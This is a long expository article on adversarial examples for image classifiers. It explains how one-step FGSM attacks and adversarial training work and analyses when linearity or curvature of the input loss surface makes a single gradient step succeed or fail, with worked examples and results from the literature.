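# Non-linear loss surfaces and the failure of one-step attacks such as FGSM

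## Attacks, adversarial training and the loss as a function of the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. It is usually a photograph in which every pixel has shifted by an amount too small for a person to notice, but an image classifier that labeled the original correctly now gives a different label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the oldest ways of making such inputs, and it needs little computation. It computes one gradient and uses it to choose the direction of a single step. Researchers use FGSM both to test classifiers and to produce training data that should make them harder to fool. The step is reliably a good one only if the classifier's error grows roughly linearly as the pixels change. On some networks it does not, including some that were trained with FGSM to resist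 attack.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the problem in deep image classifiers. They searched for a small change to an image that would maximize the network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change could fool the network. The same change could fool a different network trained on a different part of the data. Their search was slow because it ran a constrained optimizer for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with the one-step method, which was fast enough to generate new attacks throughout training.

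### The perturbation box

The task is trivial without a limit on the changes, since an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a ship. A threat model defines what the attacker may do. The most common one for images limits how much each number in the image may change.

Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as a whole brightness step from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually work with the same values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual limit is ε = 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. With x for the clean image and δ for the perturbation, the rule is

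‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to 3,072.

The images x + δ that obey this rule form the perturbation box, or ℓ∞ ball, centred on the clean image. The perturbed pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 to form a valid image. A point in the box is an adversarial example if the classifier classifies the clean image correctly but misclassifies that point.

The limit on how much each pixel may change has to be small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image uniformly grey, which makes it impossible to classify. They also treat the box of allowed changes as a rough approximation of the images that look the same to a person, and want better ones. For example, a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel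 looks the same but usually lies far outside the box.

The attacker here also knows the network's weights and can therefore compute gradients. This is the white-box setting, which is the right one for testing whether a weakness exists at all.

### One formula, two surfaces

A classifier's loss measures how badly it does on one labelled example. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Attackers want a wrong label, and they use the loss as a good but imperfect substitute for that goal. With ten classes, any loss above 2.30 guarantees a mistake and any loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer. Between those values, the label depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the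 other classes.

The loss is L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is its correct label. Most discussions of "loss landscapes" in deep learning hold the data fixed and vary θ. Training takes place on this surface, as the optimizer adjusts millions of weights to reduce the loss.

An attack uses the same formula but holds θ and y fixed and varies x to increase the loss. The loss as a function of x is called the input loss surface, and for a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 variables. A region that is flat in the weights need not be flat in the pixels, so conclusions about one surface may not hold for the other. Each image has its own input loss surface, and every update to the weights changes the shape of all of them. Training can therefore unintentionally make these surfaces less or more curved.

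The input gradient, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), is the list of slopes of this surface at one point, with one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that slightly increasing that value raises the loss, a negative entry means that slightly decreasing it does, and the size of the entry gives the rate. Strictly, these slopes hold only for tiny changes around that point. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss, and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule back through the layers. Training uses the same two passes to get slopes for the weights.

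The direction of a perturbation matters a great deal. As a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random noise added to every pixel, as large as the attack's limit. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Random noise raises the loss in some pixels and lowers it in others, so the effects mostly cancel.

### Training against the worst case

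Adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs that an attack computes afresh against the current network. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight to clean images and half to FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues put the general goal as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

E is the average over labelled examples (x, y). In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation in the box that gives the highest loss for a given network and image. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights that make this highest loss small on average. Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. A solution would cover every attack that stays within the box, including attacks nobody has invented yet, because if the highest loss in the box is low, no such attack can produce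 a high one.

In practice, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, a number with 925 digits, so checking them all is infeasible. Gradient ascent can also miss the maximum, because the surface can have many separate peaks and the climb may end on a low one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that computing the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method exists for all networks unless P = NP. They add that the maximization is inside the average, so it has to be solved separately for each image. The solutions also have to be recomputed after each weight update, because the update changes the surface.

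Adversarial training uses an attack to find a perturbation with a high loss, and treats it as the worst one. That perturbation's loss is at most the true maximum. When the loss on attacked images falls during training, either the network has become more robust or the attack has become worse at finding the maximum, and we cannot tell which from the training loss alone.

To update the weights, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to them at the perturbed image and steps downhill as usual. By Danskin's theorem, this direction lowers the worst-case loss if the perturbation is a true maximizer and the loss is smooth. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds for ordinary networks. They rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

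### FGSM and PGD

FGSM approximates the inner maximum with one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

As a procedure:

1. Run the clean image forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Run backward to get the input gradient.
3. Add ε to every pixel value whose gradient entry is positive and subtract ε from every one whose entry is negative.
4. Cut off anything that falls below 0 or above 1.

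FGSM moves each pixel value the full 8 brightness steps regardless of the size of its gradient entry. Leaving aside entries that are exactly zero and the cut-off, it therefore always lands on a corner of the box. If the loss is linear throughout the box, that corner has the highest loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

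1. Start at the clean image or at a random point in its box.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction of the sign.
4. Project back into the box (this is the Π): any value more than ε away from its clean value goes back to the nearest one allowed.
5. Repeat from step 2 until N steps are done.

PGD-10 is the version with ten steps. The attack increases the loss, despite the "descent" in its name. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 each. These add up to 14/255, more than the box allows, which leaves some steps for changing direction. A pixel value that goes up four times in a row reaches the edge of the box and stays there, but if its slope changes sign after two steps, it can move back. FGSM sets all 3,072 changes from the gradient at the clean image and cannot correct them.

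To test how close PGD gets to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the box around individual test images. The runs ended on peaks that lay far apart, but their final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team concluded that gradient-based attacks can handle the inner problem well enough, though isolated higher peaks might exist where such attacks do not find them. That seems a fair reading, but the experiment only provides evidence about the peaks that gradient-based attacks can reach and does not prove that the box contains no higher ones.

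FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass per image, and PGD with N steps needs N of each. Training then adds one more forward and backward pass to update the weights. An epoch (one run through the training data) with FGSM therefore takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) observe in *Fast Is Better than Free*. An epoch with PGD-10 takes about as much as eleven.

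Adversarial training was about 3.5 times faster with FGSM than with PGD in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026). Training the same network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 with PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image collection, the times were 8,109 and 28,575 seconds. This saving makes FGSM very attractive to anyone who wants to train many networks or very large ones.

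### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so its value depends on the attack. An attack can fail on an image because the box contains no adversarial example or because the attack missed the ones that exist, and the image counts as correctly classified either way. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

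One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Within the same box, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. FGSM therefore made the network look about ten points more robust than 20-step PGD did, even though FGSM worked fairly well on this network. Early results on adversarial training may also overstate robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they used FGSM for both training and measurement, so the error might have been higher under a slower attack.

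*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is now a standard strong test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, one of which uses no gradients, and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. On 49 published networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and the difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein still call it a minimal test.

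RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their AutoAttack results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 networks there for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best network reaches 75.28%, compared with 93.6% on clean images, so even it misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

### When one gradient is enough

Training on attacks that need little compute can fail to give a network even weak robustness. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM in about 12 minutes, and it classified 85.18% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts was 0.00%, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. When they changed only the starting point of the FGSM step, from the clean image to a random point in the box, accuracy under the same PGD attack was 44.01%.

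Pan and Yao report a much milder result for plain FGSM training, with 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two findings are probably compatible, because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD-10 on held-out images. A network that collapsed late in training would therefore appear in their table with its score from before the collapse. Their better one-step methods came within a point of the strongest PGD-trained network, at 50.49%, in less than half the time.

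One gradient per image can evidently be enough to train a robust network, but a nearly identical recipe can leave the network with no robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied when and why FGSM training works. In terms of the input loss surface, the question is when the slope at one point is enough to approximate the loss across the rest of the box, and what happens to the attack, and to a network trained on it, when it is not.

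## Local linearity and why one gradient step can be enough

FGSM picks the best corner of the perturbation box if the loss is linear throughout the box. If the slope changes on the way to the corner, the step may still be the best one or may be poor, depending on how the slope changes.

### The best step on a straight slope

Write g for the input gradient at the clean image x, and leave out θ and y, which stay fixed during an attack. Close to x,

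L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ, where gᵀδ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The right-hand side is the linearized loss, which extends the slopes at x to the whole box. Since L(x) is a constant, the attacker only has to make gᵀδ as large as possible with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Each δᵢ appears in one term and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose them separately. The term gᵢδᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Together these choices give δ = ε · sign(g), which is the FGSM step. The gain in the linearized loss is

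ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

For a linear loss with three inputs, gradient w = (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, the FGSM step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which increases the loss by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. The other seven corners of the box give 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. A step along the gradient itself, scaled to reach the edge of the box, is about (0.1, −0.033, 0.067) and gains only 0.47, because it changes the second and third inputs by less than the allowed 0.1.

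FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because the attacker may change each pixel separately by up to ε. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that each way of limiting the perturbation has a matching norm of the gradient, which determines how much the attacker can raise the loss to first order. If the limit is instead a Euclidean length of ε for the whole perturbation, the best step follows the gradient itself, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

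Andriushchenko and Flammarion state that FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation when the input gradient is constant inside the box. PGD's extra steps would then be unnecessary, because it would compute the same gradient at every step and end at the same corner as FGSM.

Linearity also makes FGSM useful for training. Goodfellow's method averages the clean loss and the loss after the attack, and on a linear loss this average is L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the training is then equivalent to penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The penalty protects against every perturbation in the box, since none can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁. In their experiments, penalizing the gradient directly also helped against attacks with many steps.

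### How the gain grows with the number of pixels

Suppose that every entry of the gradient has size m. FGSM then increases the linearized loss by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, this is about 96m. Changing each pixel value by ε in a random direction typically changes the linearized loss by only εm√n, or about 1.7m, because the terms mostly cancel. The FGSM change is therefore about 55 times as large as the change from random noise of the same size per pixel.

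Goodfellow and colleagues used the εmn formula to argue that many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output, which grows in proportion to n. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the clean activation wᵀx also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation's relative effect stays the same. They trained one linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the original 28 × 28 images and another on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. For both, the attack needed a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel to get 99% of the test digits misclassified, although the larger images had over 50 times as many pixels.

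Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the formula differently, by accounting for how weights are initialized. A unit with n inputs usually starts with weights of typical size 1/√n, so units with more inputs have smaller weights. The sizes of n such weights add up to about n/√n = √n, so the gain still rises with image size, but more slowly than Goodfellow's argument implied. They prove this growth for a wide class of standard networks before training. In their experiments, it persisted after both ordinary and PGD training, though stronger regularization weakened it.

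The two results are compatible. Freshly initialized weights are unrelated to the image, so the terms of wᵀx largely cancel, and as the number of pixels increases, the clean activation stays about the same size while the attack's effect grows. Tanay and Griffin's trained weights follow the strokes of the digits, so the clean activation grows as fast as the attack's effect. More pixels therefore help the attacker more when the network's weights are less aligned with the image.

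There are also proofs that one step is enough for random networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers networks whose output is typically about 1 in size, with its sign giving the predicted class. One step along the gradient, shorter than the input by a factor of about √n, is enough to flip the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to more activation functions. As the network and its input dimension grow, the length of the step relative to the input shrinks to zero, and the step still flips the sign with high probability. One step works even though these networks are nonlinear, but they are also untrained, and training can greatly change the shape of the surface.

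### The second-order term

The linearized loss leaves out curvature. For a loss that is smooth enough, the next term of the Taylor expansion is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope in pixel value i changes as pixel value j changes. Write s for sign(g), so that the FGSM step is εs. The loss then changes by

L(x + εs) − L(x) ≈ ε‖g‖₁ + ½ ε² sᵀHs.

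The predicted gain grows in proportion to ε and the second-order error in proportion to ε², so raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 makes the gain 4 times as large and the error 16 times as large. On a smooth loss with a non-zero gradient, FGSM therefore always raises the loss if ε is small enough, but a step in the same direction can fail at a larger ε.

The three-input example shows how. Keep the gradient at (3, −1, 2), but let the loss bend downward in every input, with −10 on the diagonal of H and zeros elsewhere. The change in the loss is now

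3δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃ − 5(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²).

| ε | Gain predicted by the gradient | Actual gain of the FGSM step | Best gain in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 2.40 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | −0.75 | 0.70 |

At ε = 0.5, the FGSM step lowers the loss relative to the clean input. The perturbation (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), which lies inside the same ε-box, would have raised the loss by 0.70.

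A bound on the curvature limits how far FGSM can fall short of the best attack. Let K be the largest absolute value that vᵀHv takes anywhere in the box, for any v with entries between −1 and 1. The true loss differs from the linearized loss by at most ½Kε². FGSM therefore gains at least ε‖g‖₁ − ½Kε², and no perturbation gains more than ε‖g‖₁ + ½Kε², so the shortfall is at most Kε². FGSM is certain to raise the loss when ε is below 2‖g‖₁/K. In the example, K is 30 and this threshold is 0.4, which is where the actual gain in the table reaches zero. FGSM usually does better than this on real losses, because the bound assumes that curvature hurts the attack as much as it can.

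The second-order term also depends on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full ε, so its step is as long as any in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the effect of length on an 18-layer network, at ε = 8/255 on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. They started from corners of the box and set more and more entries to zero, which shortened the perturbations while keeping the largest entry at ε. The linearization error (the gap between the true loss and the linearized loss) depended strongly on length for both an ordinarily trained network and a PGD-trained one. The error was also much larger along the FGSM direction than along random ones. However, they measured the error in absolute terms, and the predicted gain is also much larger along the FGSM direction, so the error may not be a larger share of the gain.

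Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that the higher-order terms, which describe the loss's curvature, could dominate for perturbations of a realistic size, but their experiments suggest that the first-order term does. The average size of the input gradient closely predicted how vulnerable their networks were. This is good evidence about typical networks of the kinds they trained, but weaker evidence about individual images, because errors in both directions can cancel in the average. It also cannot rule out that another training method would produce a network whose gradient is misleading.

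### Curved losses on which FGSM is exact

Linearity is sufficient for FGSM to find the worst perturbation, but it is not necessary. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier for two classes, has a curved loss, and FGSM is still exact on it, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. With the label y equal to 1 or −1, let r = y(wᵀx + b). This is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʳ), and its input gradient is

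−y · σ(−r) · w, where σ(−r) = 1/(1 + eʳ).

The gradient is always a multiple of w. As the attacker moves through the box, the factor σ(−r) changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The loss rises whenever the margin falls, and the lowest margin in the box is r − ε‖w‖₁, at the corner that FGSM steps to.

With the earlier vector w = (3, −1, 2) now used as the weights of a logistic regression model, suppose that y = 1, ε = 0.1 and the clean margin is 0.5. The FGSM step is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.6 to −0.1 and changes the predicted class. The loss rises by 0.270, from 0.474 to 0.744, while the linear approximation gives a rise of 0.227. The approximation misses about a sixth of the true increase, but no perturbation within ε raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error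 rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate to 99%.

The worst-case loss of this model is exactly ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − r)), so a trainer can minimize it directly without running an attack. The formula penalizes large weights, but it subtracts the penalty from the margin, whereas an ordinary weight penalty is added to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the subtracted penalty can therefore fade once the model classifies the training images confidently enough, while the ordinary one does not.

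The same reasoning applies beyond logistic regression. If each partial derivative keeps its sign across the whole box, the FGSM corner has the highest loss, however much the derivatives vary in size. Moving from any other point in the box to that corner, one pixel value at a time, never lowers the loss, so no point can have a higher loss than the corner. The curved three-input loss meets this condition at ε = 0.1, where the table shows that FGSM is exactly optimal. At ε = 0.2, FGSM is not optimal because the slope in the second input changes sign once that input has moved by 0.1, and FGSM overshoots.

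With three or more classes, even a linear classifier can fail the condition. Suppose it computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_y, where pₖ is the probability of class k, wₖ is that class's weight vector and y is the correct class. The probabilities change with the image, so the gradient can change direction. The loss is still convex, so it never falls below its linear approximation, and FGSM raises it by at least ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient at the original image. A different corner of the L∞ ball, perhaps one that leads to a different wrong class, may raise it more.

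### ReLU networks and gradients that jump

Most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0) for an input z. The layers between the ReLUs only take weighted sums and add constants. As long as each ReLU's input stays on the same side of zero, the logits (the class scores before the softmax) are linear in the pixels, up to a constant. When a ReLU's input crosses zero, the unit switches on or off and the slopes of the logits jump. The logits are therefore piecewise linear, and their graphs consist of flat facets that meet at creases.

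In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) give a small example of a network with two ReLUs that takes a loan applicant's age and income and outputs an approval score and a premium. They follow a straight line through the inputs from age 20 and $30,000 a year to age 30 and $50,000. For the first third of the line, the first ReLU is off and the approval score is zero. Then that ReLU switches on and the score starts to rise. Two thirds of the way along, the second ReLU switches off and the premium, which has been falling, stays at zero. The line therefore crosses three linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each piece.

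Second derivatives at a single point don't capture any of this, because the logits have zero curvature except on a crease. For example, the one-dimensional loss z − 3 · max(z − 0.05, 0) has value 0, slope 1 and second derivative 0 at z = 0, so even the second-order formula predicts a gain of 0.1 at z = 0.1. But the slope changes to −2 at z = 0.05, so the loss at z = 0.1 is −0.05.

Inside a piece, a ReLU network behaves like the linear softmax classifier described above, so the cross-entropy loss can curve upward but never downward. An estimate of FGSM's gain that includes the matrix H at the clean image is therefore never lower than the estimate from the gradient alone. If the true gain is lower than the gradient predicts, the cause must be the creases between the clean image and the corner.

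An exact formula that also covers creases replaces H with the gradients along the way:

L(x + δ) − L(x) − gᵀδ = ∫₀¹ (∇ₓL(x + tδ) − g)ᵀδ dt.

The left-hand side is the signed linearization error. The right-hand side is the average difference between the gradient on the path and the gradient at the start, measured in the direction of the step. A crease matters if it substantially changes the slope in that direction and lies early enough on the path for the change to last.

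*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explains that, in a piecewise linear network, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is easy inside one piece. Solving this problem in every piece and taking the best answer would give an exact attack, but there are far too many pieces to search, so the paper's attack picks them at random. FGSM uses only the piece that contains the clean image and extends its slopes across the whole box.

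### The argument that networks are too linear

When Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in 2013, they suspected that the strong non-linearity of deep networks was responsible. Adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets throughout the space of images, so that a random test image almost never lands in one but always has one nearby. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause was linearity. By the εmn argument, a linear model with enough inputs already has adversarial examples. Deep networks mostly use units that behave very linearly, because this makes the networks easier to train. Even networks with S-shaped units work best if the units stay in the nearly straight middle part of their range. So a perturbation that is optimal against a linear model should also work against a deep network.

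Goodfellow and colleagues tested this argument with FGSM. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This ε is large, about eight times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but people can still read the digits. The researchers also moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted the maxout network's ten logits. The logits were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

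"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared more linear networks with a radial basis function network, which gives a class a high score only near a central example of it. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of the digits, but the model's average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This made it more robust in one sense, but it was also a far weaker classifier.

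This evidence only partly supports the claim that linearity explains why adversarial examples exist, because whether a linear classifier has them also depends on the weights it has learned. Tanay and Griffin built a counterexample from images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images ignores the left half and gives equal weight to every pixel on the right, so an attacker has to turn the right half visibly grey to change its answer. They also note that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise.

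The other claim is that the loss of an ordinary network is close enough to linear for one gradient to find a damaging perturbation. FGSM depends only on this claim, and the counterexample does not affect it. The high error rates support it less directly than they seem to, because an attack succeeds as soon as the loss rises enough to change the label. With a perturbation limit as large as 0.25, FGSM can reach that point even if the loss rises by only a small part of what the linear approximation predicts.

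### Counting linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linearity assumption directly. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where a straight line through the input space passes from one linear piece of a network to the next. They drew a line from each test image to an FGSM version that the network classified differently, and a second line to a randomly perturbed version at the same distance. They divided the number of pieces on each line by its length to get a density. The table gives the ratio of the FGSM line's density to the random line's, as a median with the middle half of the values in brackets. DiffAI is a training method designed to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove.

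| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |

In every case except DiffAI on MNIST, the FGSM line typically crossed more linear pieces than the random line. This is probably because FGSM's changes add up inside the network instead of cancelling, so they push more ReLU inputs across zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation's core assumption is false. They are clearly right about the strict form of that assumption, in which an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece.

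But FGSM does not need the strict form, and the number of pieces is a poor guide to the size of the linearization error. A function with a thousand linear pieces whose slopes all lie between 0.99 and 1.01 is much closer to a straight line than one with two pieces of slope 1 and −1. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the average gradient along lines from an all-black image to CIFAR-10 test images, which are much longer than any line inside a perturbation box. On three networks, these lines crossed about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average. Yet between 92 and 223 evenly spaced gradients were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact result, leaving aside outliers that needed more than 1,000. Most creases on these lines evidently changed the gradient only a little, or in ways that cancelled out. A couple of hundred gradients is still far more than the one that FGSM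 uses.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized that the gradient only has to stay reasonably constant, so they also measured how much it changes. They compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient in each piece along the FGSM line, weighting the pieces by length. The average difference was more than 250%, which they took as further evidence against the linear explanation. This is a more serious objection than the piece counts, but the figure probably combines changes in the gradient's direction with changes in its length. On the usual definition of relative error, a gradient that reverses completely without changing length differs from the original by 200%. Since the average was higher than that, many gradients along the line must have been longer than the first. A gradient that only becomes longer does not harm FGSM. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient grows about 75-fold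 as the margin falls from 5 to 0, and FGSM is exact throughout.

The count included only FGSM lines that ended at an image the network classified differently, so the attack had worked each time, even though the lines crossed all those creases. The experiment shows that ordinary networks are far from strictly linear and that FGSM can succeed despite a good deal of non-linearity.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that, along FGSM lines, ordinarily trained networks had about three times as many pieces per unit of length as DiffAI networks on both datasets. The ordinarily trained networks had 1.48 times as many as PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 but only 0.88 times as many on MNIST, so PGD training does not always reduce the count. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network more robust or training for robustness removes pieces as a side effect.

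## How curvature makes a one-step attack miss

Curvature can make FGSM fail in two ways. In an overshoot, the direction is right but the step is too long. In a misdirection, the slope at the clean image leads the attack away from the high losses. Smaller steps, more steps and a random start can help, but how much they help depends on which failure occurs. In the examples below, all distances are in units of 1/255 and ε is 8. The curves are smooth, but a ReLU network can produce nearly the same shapes with many small kinks.

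### Overshoot

Let t be the average distance that the pixel values have moved in the FGSM direction, so that t = 0 is the clean image and t = 8 is the FGSM corner. Suppose that the loss depends only on t:

L(t) = 3 + t − t²/6, for t from 0 to 8.

The slope at the clean image is 1, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 11 at the FGSM corner. The true slope is 1 − t/3, which reaches zero at t = 3, where the loss peaks at 4.5. The loss then falls, returning to the clean value of 3 at t = 6 and reaching 0.33 at the corner. FGSM has produced an abnormal adversarial example, an attacked input with a lower loss than the clean one.

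A loss of 3 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of 5%, so it gets this clean image wrong. The attack lowers the loss to 0.33, which raises the probability to 72% and corrects the mistake. Such corrections are one way for accuracy on FGSM images to exceed accuracy on clean images, a pattern that *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes in networks that have collapsed during one-step training.

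The curve 0.4 + t − t²/8 shows a more dangerous case. The loss is 0.4 at both ends, so the network classifies the clean image and the FGSM image correctly. Halfway along, at t = 4, the loss is 2.4, which guarantees that a ten-class network misclassifies the image. A test that uses only FGSM would count this image as robust.

On the first curve, any single step shorter than 6 raises the loss, and steps of 2 and 4 both bring it to 4.33. But the best length differs between images, and if the loss were linear, a step of 3 would achieve only three eighths of the available gain. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) found this trade-off in training, where larger steps made the attack stronger and the network more robust until they caused a collapse.

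PGD with steps of 2 handles the overshoot well. It moves to t = 2 and then to t = 4, where the slope is negative, so the next step goes back to t = 2. It keeps alternating between these points, and its loss stays at 4.33. But extra steps do not help if they are too long. With steps of 8, the attack would keep jumping between the clean image and the FGSM corner, and its loss would never exceed 3.

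A random start helps here only by shortening the step. Moving 3,072 pixel values at random within the box changes t by only about 0.08, because the movements mostly cancel. If the attack then takes a full step of 8 and projects back into the box, the half of the pixel values that started in the FGSM direction end at 8. The other half end between 0 and 8, or at 4 on average. This makes t about 6 and the loss about 3, which is higher than 0.33 but no higher than the loss on the clean image. In *Make Some Noise*, De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) measured the same shortening on real images, where projecting back after a random start reduced the part of the perturbation that came from the gradient step.

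*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proposed a different random start. The attack first moves each pixel value up or down at random by a fixed amount, then uses the rest of ε for the gradient step. If it splits ε into two steps of 4, it reaches t ≈ 4 and a loss of 4.33.

FGSM does overshoot on real networks. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, tested 100 points along the FGSM direction for each training image. When their network, trained with a one-step attack, lost its robustness to PGD, it began to misclassify images partway along the line while still classifying them correctly at the full step. The average size of PGD's perturbations also shrank, as one would expect if the highest losses had moved inside the box. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*,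 plotted the average loss against FGSM's step size. The loss rose steadily for a PGD-trained network, but not for an FGSM-trained one.

### Misdirection

Now suppose that the loss depends on a single pixel value. Let u be the change in that value, from −8 to 8, and let the change in the loss be

u − 2 sin u.

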